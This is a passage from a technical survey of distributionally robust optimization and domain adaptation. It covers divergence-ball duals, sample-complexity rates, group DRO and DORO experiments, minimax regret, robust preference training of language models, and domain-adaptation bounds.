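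When η = 1 in the example, only the loss of 2 exceeds η, by 1, so the average excess is 0.1. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.5, and adding η gives 1.5. Any η between 0 and 1 also gives 1.5, while η = 2 gives 2 and η = −1 gives 5.5.

P is the only distribution in the formula. For a fixed rule and fixed λ and η, the formula is an ordinary average, which the learner can estimate from a sample from P. The learner needs uniform convergence over the rules, as usual, and over only two additional numbers, λ and η.

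*Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (Li, 2026) applies this argument to losses between −B and B. The best η then lies in the same range, and the best λ lies between 0 and 2B/ρ. Applying Hoeffding's inequality at each point of a fine grid over this rectangle, with a union bound, nearly completes the proof. The remaining difficulty is that the quantity inside the average can be enormous when λ is small, because the adversary can then use enormous factors. Li caps the factors at t and proves that this lowers the worst-case risk by at most Bρ·t/f(t). If f(t)/t grows without limit, a large enough cap makes this error arbitrarily small.

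### The price of protecting against rare events

Suppose a learner has 10,000 examples and wants to protect a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population. The estimate of the subgroup's loss then rests on about 100 examples. If a classifier errs on 0.5% of all cases, the sample will contain about 50 errors, give or take 7, so the estimated overall error rate is accurate to about 0.07 percentage points. But all those errors could belong to the same 1% of people, so the estimated error rate for the worst 1% is 50%, give or take 7 points. In general, Li finds that estimating CVaR (the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases) to within ε takes on the order of B²/(αε²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. For α = 1%, that is a hundred times as many as for an ordinary average.

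CVaR limits the effect of rare events because it can multiply an event's probability by at most 1/α. Total variation has no such limit. Suppose a rule's loss is 1 in a one-in-a-million event and 0 otherwise. At radius 0.5, its worst-case risk is 50%. The risk would still be 50% if the event's probability were one in a trillion, but it would be 0 if the event were impossible under P, because multiplying a probability of 0 always gives 0. No fixed number of examples can reliably distinguish an impossible event from one that is rare enough. Li proves that, for this reason, no estimation method works for total variation or any other divergence where f(t)/t stays bounded.

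One remedy is to make the adversary stronger by letting Q include outcomes that never occur under P. The worst-case risk is then 50% whether or not the event is possible, so the learner no longer has to find out. Li shows that, with this change, the number of examples needed no longer depends on P.

For KL divergence, estimation is possible but can require an extremely large number of examples. At radius 0.5, the adversary can raise an event's probability from about one in a million to 5%, so a learner that must detect such events needs about a million examples. To detect every event that can rise to 2.5%, it needs about 50 billion. Li's upper and lower bounds both grow exponentially with Bρ/ε.

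Between these extremes is a family of divergences named after Cressie and Read, in which f(t) grows like t^k for some order k above 1 (here k is not a number of distributions). Chi-square is the case k = 2, KL is the limit as k falls to 1, and CVaR corresponds to infinite k. For this family the best λ has an explicit form, and the dual needs only one number:

worst-case risk = min over η of { c·(E_P[max(loss − η, 0)^k*])^(1/k*) + η }

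with c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) and k* = k/(k − 1). This k* is the conjugate exponent of k, defined by 1/k + 1/k* = 1, and has nothing to do with the dual VC dimension d*.

Duchi and Namkoong prove that if the learner minimizes this quantity on n examples, its worst-case risk exceeds the lowest in the class by at most the order of

n^(−1/max(k*, 2))

up to logarithmic factors. The result assumes bounded losses and a class that a limited number of rules can approximate closely at every input. They also prove that no method can improve on this dependence on n for every distribution.

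When k is at least 2, k* is at most 2 and the rate is n^(−1/2), as in ordinary agnostic learning. The rate is slower when k is below 2. For k = 1.5, k* is 3, so halving the error takes eight times as many examples instead of four. For k = 1.25, k* is 5 and it takes 32 times as many.

The lower bound again comes from rare events. An event of probability 1/n has more than a one-in-three chance of never appearing in a sample of n examples. The adversary can raise its probability to within a constant factor of (1/n)^(1/k*), so an error of that size is unavoidable.

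These rates are for the hardest distributions. Duchi and Namkoong show that for a fixed distribution, with smooth enough losses and a unique best rule, the learned parameters approach their limit at the usual n^(−1/2) rate.

### When the loss is simply right or wrong

For classification errors, every f-divergence ball has a special structure. The adversary wants to raise the total probability of the cases that the rule gets wrong, and gains nothing from treating one of them differently from another. The worst-case risk therefore depends on the rule only through its ordinary error rate p. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, give the formula for chi-square:

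worst-case error = p + √(2ρ·p·(1 − p)) for p below 1/(1 + 2ρ), and 1 from there on

At radius 0.5, an error rate of 1% becomes 11%, 4% becomes 24%, and 50% becomes 100%.

A rule with a lower error rate never has a higher worst-case error, so ordinary ERM already minimizes the worst-case error on the sample. Considering the ball of nearby distributions changes what the learner can guarantee, but gives no reason to choose a different rule.

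The clinic's two rules from the first section show why this can be disappointing. Suppose the second population, where A errs on 30% of records and B on 15%, supplies a tenth of the pooled records. Then A errs on 7.5% of all the records and B on 15%. On its worst tenth of the records, A errs on 75% and B on 100%. The ball with α = 10% contains the second population, but also every other tenth, including one made up entirely of B's mistakes. So A does better on the criterion, although B is better for the second population.

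When losses vary in size, optimizing for the worst distribution in the ball can protect a minority group, even if the learner never sees group labels. Duchi and Namkoong consider estimating a single number for several hidden groups under squared error. If 90% of the data scatter around 0 and 10% around 10, minimizing average loss gives an estimate of 1. Minimizing CVaR instead moves the estimate to 5, the best compromise between the groups, as α shrinks toward 0.

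Even when ERM finds the right classifier, guaranteeing a low worst-case error takes more data than guaranteeing an equally low ordinary error. To keep the worst-case error below 10% in a chi-square ball of radius 0.5, the ordinary error must be below about 0.85%. In the realizable case, guaranteeing this takes about twelve times as many examples as guaranteeing an ordinary error of 10%. The table shows how the sample size scales with the VC dimension d and ε for a fixed radius, omitting constants, logarithms and the dependence on δ.

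| | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | d/ε | d/ε² |
| Chi-square ball, upper bound by Zhou and Liu, 2023 | d/ε² | d/ε⁴ |
| Chi-square ball, 2026 | d/ε² | d/ε² |
| Ball of order k = 1.5, 2026 | d/ε³ | d/ε³ |

Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove the bounds in the 2026 rows, along with matching lower bounds. In general, the exponent of 1/ε is k* in the realizable case and max(k*, 2) in the agnostic case, in line with Duchi and Namkoong's rate. But Duchi and Namkoong's method of approximating the class can fail for classes of finite VC dimension, and their bound becomes infinite as the radius shrinks to zero. The new bounds cover every class of finite VC dimension and approach those of ordinary learning in the same limit.

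The improvement for chi-square comes from treating small and large error rates differently. The square root in the formula rises steeply near p = 0, so a small mistake in estimating p there greatly changes the worst-case error. But the estimate is more accurate when p is small. The earlier analysis combined the steepest slope with the least accurate estimate, but the two can't occur together. The correct learning rates for KL balls are still unknown, and Aigner-Horev and colleagues suggest that they may not be polynomial in 1/ε.

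### Moving the data instead of reweighting it

The divergence balls in the table contain only distributions that reweight the kinds of data P produces. If a hospital buys a scanner whose images are unlike any in the training distribution, no ball contains the distribution of those images, however large its radius.

A Wasserstein ball does allow new inputs. The 1-Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other. The same pricing argument applies, with λ now the price of a unit of travel:

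worst-case risk = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_P[ max over z of (loss at z − λ·distance from x to z) ] }

This equality holds under mild conditions. In the first section's example, every input sits at 0, the rule errs only at 1 or beyond, and the average movement is at most 0.1. The maximum in the formula is then 1 − λ if λ is below 1, because moving an input to 1 adds 1 to the error and subtracts only λ, and 0 otherwise. The total, 0.1λ + max(1 − λ, 0), is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.1, matching the 10% error rate from that section.

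The expectation is again over P alone, so the learner can estimate it from a sample. But this requires finding the worst new position for every example, which can be hard when the loss is a complicated function of the input. Duchi and Namkoong note that tractable versions exist only in restrictive cases.

The guarantee also depends on a meaningful distance between inputs. Suppose a record contains a patient's age in years and a blood protein level in grams per litre. If the clinic switches to milligrams per litre, the same change in that level counts a thousand times as much, and the ball contains different distributions. An f-divergence doesn't depend on units, because it compares only probabilities.

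### A radius that shrinks and a radius that stays

Some uses of DRO assume no shift. The test data come from P, and the ball around the sample corrects for sampling error. ERM tends to pick a rule that performs better on the sample than on P, a bias that Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the optimizer's curse. The ball counteracts this bias, and its radius should shrink as n grows.

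For a chi-square ball of radius ρ/n, the worst-case average is

sample average + √(2ρ)·(standard deviation of the losses)/√n

as long as no weight reaches zero. With ρ = 2, this is the sample average plus two standard errors. A rule with erratic losses pays a larger penalty than one with steady losses, and the penalty vanishes as data accumulate.

Protection against shift needs a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows, because collecting more data from last year's patients doesn't make next year's more similar to them. The results of Duchi and Namkoong and of Aigner-Horev and colleagues concern this case. They consider the worst-case risk over a ball around the true distribution P, which the learner approximates with a ball of the same radius around the sample. With unlimited data, the learned rule still minimizes this worst-case risk, which generally remains above the ordinary risk.

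### Bounds that depend less on the class

A ball that corrects sampling error can be small enough to act as a penalty, as above, or large enough to contain P with high probability. The small ball usually excludes P, so its guarantee still depends on the number of rules in the class or some other measure of the class's complexity. In *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022) point out that a ball containing P removes this dependence.

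Suppose a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the sample contains the true distribution P, and the best rule's loss changes by at most s per unit of distance. The learned rule minimizes worst-case loss over the ball, so its true loss is at most the best rule's worst-case loss. That worst-case loss is at most ρs above the best rule's sample loss, which is within ρs of its true loss. The learned rule's true loss is therefore at most 2ρs above the best rule's. For a given ρ, this bound depends only on the best rule's sensitivity s, not on the number of rules in the class.

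The drawback is that the radius must be large. Liu and colleagues explain that for continuous data with N > 2 coordinates, it must be of order n^(−1/N), where n is the number of training examples. With ten coordinates, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as many examples.

An f-divergence ball around the sample can't contain a continuous P at any useful radius, because the n sample points together have probability zero under P. Liu and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of ball, so Q can shift the data slightly as well as reweight them. Their version of the KL ball gives an upper bound on the true loss that holds for all rules at once, with only minimal assumptions about the losses. The chance that the bound fails for some rule shrinks exponentially with n, at a rate the learner sets by choosing the radius.

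Iyengar and colleagues instead centre the set of distributions on a fitted model rather than on the sample. For example, if the data follow a normal distribution with known variances and correlations, the learner has to estimate only its mean. The error in the centre is then of order √(N/n) instead of n^(−1/N). For N = 10 coordinates and n = 10,000 examples, these are about 0.03 and 0.4, ignoring constants. If the data aren't normal, the distance from P to the closest model remains in the bound however large n is. The method is therefore most attractive when data are scarce and the model is nearly right.

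### Choosing the ball for a shift

The learner can't use any of these calculations to determine how far future data will differ from past data. Duchi and Namkoong say the most important limitation of their approach is the lack of guidance on choosing the divergence and the radius. They also note that their ball allows shifts in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, whereas traditional methods for adapting to a new population assume that the probability of each label given the input stays the same. If only some patients with identical measurements have the disease, the adversary can change that fraction, even if the user expects only the distribution of measurements to change.

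The paper proposes two heuristics for choosing the order k and the radius of the ball. The first sorts the training data by outcome into five equal groups, trains on 80% of each, and picks the values with the lowest loss on the worst group's held-out data. The second uses a small extra sample from a group known to do worse than average. Both worked in its simulations, but the formal guarantee covers only distributions inside the ball the learner finally chooses.

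## Why do worst-case training methods often fail to beat ordinary training?

A large neural network can fit every training example, and when it does, it often reaches much the same solution whichever examples the training emphasizes. When the emphasis does change the solution, it can still fail to help because the emphasized examples may be mislabeled or come from a population on which every rule does badly. Worst-case training has still beaten ordinary training by wide margins in experiments where the groups were known and the network was kept from fitting the data perfectly.

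### Group DRO on three datasets

If the training data record each example's group, the learner can use group DRO instead of a ball of nearby distributions. Group DRO minimizes the highest average loss among the groups, which protects against every mixture of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* on three datasets in which a misleading feature usually occurs with the label.

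In Waterbirds, the network must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, it must recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it must classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions. The smallest group consists of the 1,521 pairs, out of 206,175, that contain such a word even though the first sentence implies the second.

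The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the worst group in the test data. Early stopping ends training before the network fits every example.

| | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, early stopping | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

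After full training, both methods were right on at least 99% of the training examples in every group. Group DRO then beat ordinary training by 17 points on Waterbirds, but by less than a point on MultiNLI and not at all on CelebA. A strong penalty on the size of the network's weights had much the same effect as early stopping on the two image datasets, but didn't help on MultiNLI.

Early stopping greatly lowered ERM's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, so the last two columns exaggerate the benefit of DRO. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and training length separately for each method. They also included a simpler method that samples every group equally often.

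| | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO still beat ERM by 11 to 41 points, and its average accuracy over all groups was only 1.4 to 3.5 points lower. But on the image datasets, equal sampling alone achieved most of the gain. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than ERM because some groups are harder to fit than others and equal sampling doesn't adjust for this.

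Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, this gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant that the user tunes. This gives small groups more weight in training, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

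### Larger comparisons

These gains depend on knowing the groups and on test data that mix the same groups. Two larger projects from 2021 were less encouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a suite of tests for domain generalization, in which the test data come from an environment absent from the training data. Koh and colleagues built WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in real applications. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) reports that in most cases on these benchmarks, neither reweighting nor any variant of DRO improved on ERM, even with early stopping.

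Those results predate the pretrained models now in use, so the methods may rank differently today. The general assessment had changed little by April 2025, when Zhai wrote in *Contextures* that heuristics such as reweighting usually don't work as expected under distribution shift. Two papers from 2026 report gains from DRO, one for ensembles of image classifiers and the other for language models, but neither repeats the 2021 comparisons.

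### Different weights, same solution

Zhai and colleagues' 2022 paper explains such failures with a theorem about reweighting methods, which train on a weighted average of the losses. The weights can change during training, as they do in group DRO.

A small linear model shows the mechanism. It has three coefficients, which all start at 0, and two training examples. The input (1, 0, 1) has target 1, and the input (0, 1, 1) has target −1. Infinitely many choices of coefficients fit both examples, including (1, −1, 0) and (0, −2, 1). But each step of gradient descent on the squared error adds multiples of the two inputs to the coefficients, so training can reach only the choices of the form

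a·(1, 0, 1) + b·(0, 1, 1)

Of these, only a = 1 and b = −1 fits both examples. Training therefore ends at (1, −1, 0) whether the examples count equally or one counts 99 times as much as the other, though the weights do affect the path training takes and its speed.

The same argument works for any linear model with linearly independent training inputs, provided the training error goes to zero. For example, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 coefficients on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. ERM, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same coefficients. For neural networks trained with squared error, the theorem guarantees that the difference between the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network vanishes as the width grows.

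Classifiers are usually trained to minimize the logistic loss. If a linear model can separate the data, this loss has no minimum, so the coefficients grow forever. Their direction still converges to the same limit, however the training examples are weighted. That limit is the classifier with the largest margin, the one whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

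A penalty on large coefficients can restore the effect of the weights, but only if it is strong enough to prevent a near-perfect fit. In the small example, suppose the learner adds μ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the weighted squared error. With μ = 0.1, equal weights give predictions of 0.83 and −0.83, while weights of 90% and 10% give 0.92 and −0.42. With μ = 0.001, the predictions are within 0.01 of their targets under either weighting. Zhai and colleagues prove a general version for wide networks with squared error. If the training loss falls below ε despite the penalty, the predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most the order of √ε.

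This agrees with the CelebA and MultiNLI results, where group DRO had a large effect only when the network didn't fit all the training data. But the 17-point gain on Waterbirds after full training doesn't match the theorem. The theorem assumes extremely wide networks and unlimited training time, and it doesn't extend to wide networks trained with the logistic loss and no penalty. It is therefore better evidence of how practical networks tend to behave than of how they always behave.

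Besides regularization, more data or pretraining can help, because the solution depends on the training examples and the starting point. In the small example, starting from (0, 0, 3) instead of zero leads to (0, −2, 1). The learner can also change the loss function. Some losses give smaller groups larger margins. Others decrease more slowly than the logistic loss, which lets the weights influence the final direction.

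### Outliers and wrong labels

Without group labels, DRO has to identify the cases that need protection by their large losses. But a wrong label also produces a large loss, especially if the rule is good. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and a rule has its highest losses on those examples. They carry 2% of the weight in ERM, 20% if the learner minimizes the average loss over the worst 10% of cases, and all of it if the learner considers only the worst 2%.

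Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *DORO* using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. They compared ERM with chi-square DRO and with DRO based on CVaR, the average loss over the worst cases. Both DRO methods had lower accuracy than ERM, on average and on the worst demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated strongly during training. They then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, DRO performed well and was stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got only slightly worse, but both DRO methods got much worse and became unstable again.

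The DORO method builds this filter into training. In each batch, it discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The groups overlap, and the training didn't use them. CelebA is the hair-colour task again, and CivilComments is a WILDS dataset of online comments, some toxic.

| | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square DRO | Chi-square with DORO |
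|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO did better than plain DRO in every row, though some of the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Plain DRO doesn't always do worse than ERM. On CelebA, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 12 points but lowered average accuracy from 95% to 83%.

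Zhai and colleagues also bound the damage when a fraction ε of the data is arbitrarily bad. As the tails of the loss distribution get lighter, the rates in their bounds approach ε for CVaR and √ε for chi-square. No learner can improve these rates. With 1% bad data, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1, so the damage is limited to about those amounts, ignoring constants.

A loss-based filter can't distinguish errors from rare cases that are hard to learn. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so a filter that discards 1% could remove all of it. In the experiments, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as the discarded fraction ε increased, with the best results at ε = 0.5%. The best worst-case share α was about 25% for both DORO methods, far above the 0.8% that would guarantee protection for the smallest group.

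Zhai and colleagues also used group labels to choose among the trained models, picking the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. They tried several ways of choosing without group labels, but none was satisfactory. A user without group labels should therefore expect worse results than those in the table.

Milder reweighting may carry less risk. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a different share of the highest-loss examples in every batch, from 50% to 100%. The average of their predictions was right on 96.4% of test images, against 95.7% for an ordinary ensemble. Disagreement among the networks was also a better sign that an image came from a different dataset. With five networks, this advantage over ensembles trained without DRO remained when 10% or 20% of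 the training labels were wrong. The method at most doubles an example's weight, so if 20% of the labels are wrong, those examples get at most 40% of the total weight. Wang and colleagues didn't measure accuracy on the worst group.

### Noise that no rule can remove

Even with known groups and correct labels, one population can determine the worst-case loss simply because its outcomes are hard to predict. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two populations and squared error. In population 1, the outcome is always 0.1. In population 2, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best prediction, 0.5, has an expected loss of 0.25. The learner must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for everyone.

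| Prediction | Loss in population 1 | Loss in population 2 | Largest loss | Largest excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6, which lowers the loss in population 2 by 0.03 but raises it in population 1 by 0.21. Minimax regret optimization instead minimizes the largest excess risk and chooses 0.3.

If the learner may predict any number, DRO chooses 0.5. It would make the same choice for any population 1 outcome between 0 and 1, because the loss there would never exceed the unavoidable loss of 0.25 in population 2. Minimax regret chooses 0.3, halfway between the two means, which has an excess risk of 0.04 in each population.

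The guarantee covers a finite set of distributions, each a reweighting of the training distribution that makes no example more than B times as likely. It assumes losses between 0 and 1 that change at a limited rate with the prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule's excess risk on every distribution in the set is at most

lowest worst-case excess risk in the class + order of ( √(B·c/n) + B·c/n )

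where c grows with the complexity of the class and the logarithms of the number of distributions and of 1/δ. The guarantee is useful if some rule is close to the best on all the distributions at once. DRO's corresponding guarantee limits only the loss itself, not the excess risk.

For squared error and a convex class of rules, the sampling error of ordinary training shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, because excess risk compares two rules on the same examples and much of the noise cancels. Agarwal and Zhang show that distributionally robust optimization (DRO) can't reach the faster rate for its own objective under the same conditions.

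Minimax regret can also make the worse choice. Agarwal and Zhang describe a class of three rules, shown here with a gap of 0.01 between the last two on distribution 1:

| | Loss on distribution 1 | Loss on distribution 2 | Largest loss | Largest excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Rule 2 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Rule 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret chooses rule 2, although rule 3 would cut the loss on distribution 2 by more than half and raise the loss on distribution 1 by only 0.01. DRO chooses rule 3. Minimax regret chooses rule 2 because of rule 1, which neither method would choose but which sets a benchmark of zero on distribution 1. Without rule 1 in the class, minimax regret would choose rule 3 too.

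The method also takes a lot of computation because the learner doesn't know the lowest attainable losses. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm runs ERM on reweighted data in every round, and they suggest n² rounds for n examples, which is 100 million rounds for 10,000 examples. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training an additional model for each distribution alongside the main one, to estimate the lowest losses with increasing accuracy. For k distributions, this method needs about k/ε² examples in total, up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly optimal. The proof requires convex losses, though, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

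Minimax regret has no advantage on the sample when a network can fit every training example, because the lowest measured loss is zero on every distribution and the measured excess risk therefore equals the measured loss.

### Objective, optimization or uncertainty set?

Poor accuracy on the worst group is not enough to show which part of a method failed. If the worst-case loss is still high on the training data, the optimization may be at fault. Fixed weights can cause this even when the objective is right. For convex losses, some choice of weights always makes the DRO solution optimal. But Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex loss on two data points for which every choice of weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0, while DRO attains 0.6. Their algorithm updates the weights during training, much as Hedge does in multi-distribution learning. It takes less than 5% longer than ordinary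 training, but its convergence guarantee covers only convex losses.

After full training on CelebA, the network classified practically all the training examples in every group correctly, so the optimization had succeeded. Test accuracy was 41% because the network generalized poorly from the sample to the population, a problem that calls for regularization or more data from the small groups.

On COMPAS, DRO's training and test losses fell steadily while its accuracy jumped up and down, so Zhai and colleagues ruled out a failure of optimization there too. The uncertainty set was too large because it included distributions made up largely of outliers. A set can also be too small, as when the test data come from an environment outside it. Minimizing the worst-case loss more accurately doesn't fix either problem.

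In Agarwal and Zhang's two-population example, DRO's uncertainty set contains exactly the right distributions, and there is no sampling or optimization error. DRO still chooses 0.6, so only a different objective can change the result.

### Language models trained on preferences

Developers often train language models on comparisons in which people say which of two answers they prefer. The models' users may have different preferences, so several groups have used DRO to protect against this shift.

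*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) builds on REBEL, which samples two answers to a prompt and obtains a reward for each. REBEL then adjusts the model to minimize the squared error between the change in the answers' relative log-probability and the difference in their rewards. The paper's robust versions minimize the worst-case squared error over a KL, chi-square or Wasserstein ball of distributions.

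In one experiment, Sahu and Wells trained the small language model GPT-2 on preferences that gave 10% weight to a score for anger and 90% to a score for fear. They tested it on 64 prompts with every mixture of the two scores. The rewards of plain REBEL and of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, fell as the mixture moved away from the one used in training. The rewards of the robust versions fell less, and the chi-square version was the most stable.

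In another experiment, Sahu and Wells trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on answers that a separate reward model had scored for qualities such as honesty. They tested it on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. On those three, the robust versions of REBEL did better than robust versions of DPO, which did better than plain DPO. They also report that their method outperformed earlier ones on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences they used only for testing.

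These comparisons include the same method without DRO, so they provide some evidence that the worst-case objective itself helps. Each REBEL update also keeps the model close to its previous version, which may act as the regularization that group DRO needed. But the shift in the emotion experiment is between two known scores, and reward models, not people, rated the answers in the first two experiments. The largest model had eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

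The theory also doesn't guarantee protection against every change in users. For linear rewards and a simple class of models with d parameters, Sahu and Wells prove that the squared error in the parameters learned from n training examples falls like d/n for KL and Wasserstein balls, compared with √(d/n) in earlier analyses of robust preference training. The error is measured from the best parameters for the chosen ball, so the result doesn't show that the ball contains the users' real preferences. For the Wasserstein ball, the practical algorithm replaces the worst case with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the data. The result that justifies this approximation assumes that the ball's radius shrinks like 1/√n, but protection against a lasting change in preferences requires a fixed radius.

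## What can be promised on distributions the learner has never seen?

We can guarantee nothing about a learner's error on a new distribution unless some assumption connects that distribution to the training data. If the new distribution comes from the same source as many training distributions, we can guarantee low error on most distributions from that source. A guarantee for the worst possible distribution needs stronger assumptions, either about how far the distribution can shift or about what stays the same when it does.

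### Two worlds with the same training data

So far, the learner could sample every distribution in the uncertainty set, or the set was a ball around the training distribution. Suppose instead that a clinic has records only of adults and wants a rule for children. In one world every child has the disease, and in another no child has it. The adults are the same in both worlds, so the learner gets the same data and outputs the same rule. If that rule diagnoses the disease in a share q of the children, its error on children is 1 − q in the first world and q in the second. One of these is at least 50%, however many adults the clinic has tested. A learner can guarantee a lower error only if it is allowed to decline to answer.

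A small hypothesis class doesn't guarantee generalization to unseen distributions. For example, a class of two rules that agree on every adult and disagree on every child has VC dimension 1, but data on adults give no reason to prefer either rule, even if one is perfect for everyone. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves more generally that, however small the class and however large the training set, some division of the inputs into a training region and a test region makes generalization fail for some target rule.

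### One source and one target

In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled examples from one distribution, the source, and needs a rule for another, the target, from which it may have only unlabelled inputs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every rule h in the class satisfies

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ · divergence + joint error

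The divergence depends only on the inputs. Any two rules in the class disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between these rates over all pairs of rules. The joint error is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class attains, and h* is the rule that attains it.

Suppose h errs on 5% of the source, half the divergence is 8 points, and h* errs on 3% of the source and 4% of the target. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them errs, so they disagree on at most 8% of inputs. Moving to the target can raise this by at most 8 points, to 16%. Where they agree, h errs only if h* does, so the target error of h is at most 16% + 4% = 20%. The general proof follows the same steps.

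The learner can estimate the source error from source labels and the divergence from unlabelled inputs, but estimating the divergence can take a lot of data. For a class of VC dimension 10 and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the bound still adds about 20 percentage points for sampling error at 95% confidence.

The joint error is the term the learner can't check without target labels, because it includes the target error of h*. Suppose the target has the same inputs as the source, but with every label reversed. The divergence is zero, and the source error may be zero too. But a rule with source error e has target error 1 − e, so the joint error is 1. The learner can't detect this from unlabelled data, which look the same whether or not the labels are reversed. In the example with two rules for adults and children, the learner can detect the risk from unlabelled data. The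 rules never disagree on adults and always disagree on children, so half the divergence is 1, the largest possible value.

Many methods assume covariate shift, meaning that the probability of each label given the input stays the same. This excludes reversed labels on the same inputs, but Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that learning can still fail if the inputs are similar but no rule does well on both distributions, or if such a rule exists but the inputs differ. The two rules for adults and children illustrate the second failure.

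Suppose the training inputs are the even numbers up to a million, the test inputs are the odd ones, and each rule labels 1 every number above some cutoff. Any two rules disagree on almost the same share of even and odd numbers, so the divergence between the two input distributions is close to zero. The covariate shift assumption holds trivially, because no number occurs in both sets. Yet every odd number may have the opposite label to its even neighbours.

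Unlabelled target data can still help under stronger assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even when a small class contains a perfect rule for the target. But in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled, and the number of labelled examples needed depends on the VC dimension in the usual way.

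A popular approach reduces the divergence by transforming the inputs until source and target look alike, but this can raise the joint error. Suppose 10% of source cases and 50% of target cases are positive, and the transformed inputs have identical distributions. Any rule then predicts "positive" for the same share q of both. Its error rate is at least |q − 0.1| on the source and |q − 0.5| on the target, so the two rates add up to at least 0.4. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound on the joint error for methods of this kind.

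A mismatch between the training and test distributions isn't always harmful. In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) shows that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), some problems can be learned in polynomial time from a suitable training distribution but not from the test distribution itself.

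### How many domains are enough?

With data from many distributions, the learner can look for a rule that works on all of them. This literature calls a distribution of input-label pairs a domain. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that the k training domains are independent draws from a meta-distribution, a probability distribution over domains. For example, the domains might be hospitals picked at random from a national list. The goal is a rule whose error is at most τ on all but a share γ of new domains drawn the same way. The paper also assumes that some rule in the class has error at most τ − α on every domain, so α is the slack between the achievable error and the guaranteed error.

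Min-max ERM picks the rule with the lowest measured worst-case risk over the training domains. Suppose rule 1 errs on 30% of cases in every domain, while rule 2 makes no errors in half the domains and errs on 50% of cases in the others. Ordinary ERM on the pooled data will tend to choose rule 2, whose average error is 25%. Min-max ERM chooses rule 1 if the sample includes at least one domain where rule 2 errs, which is about 99.9% likely with ten domains.

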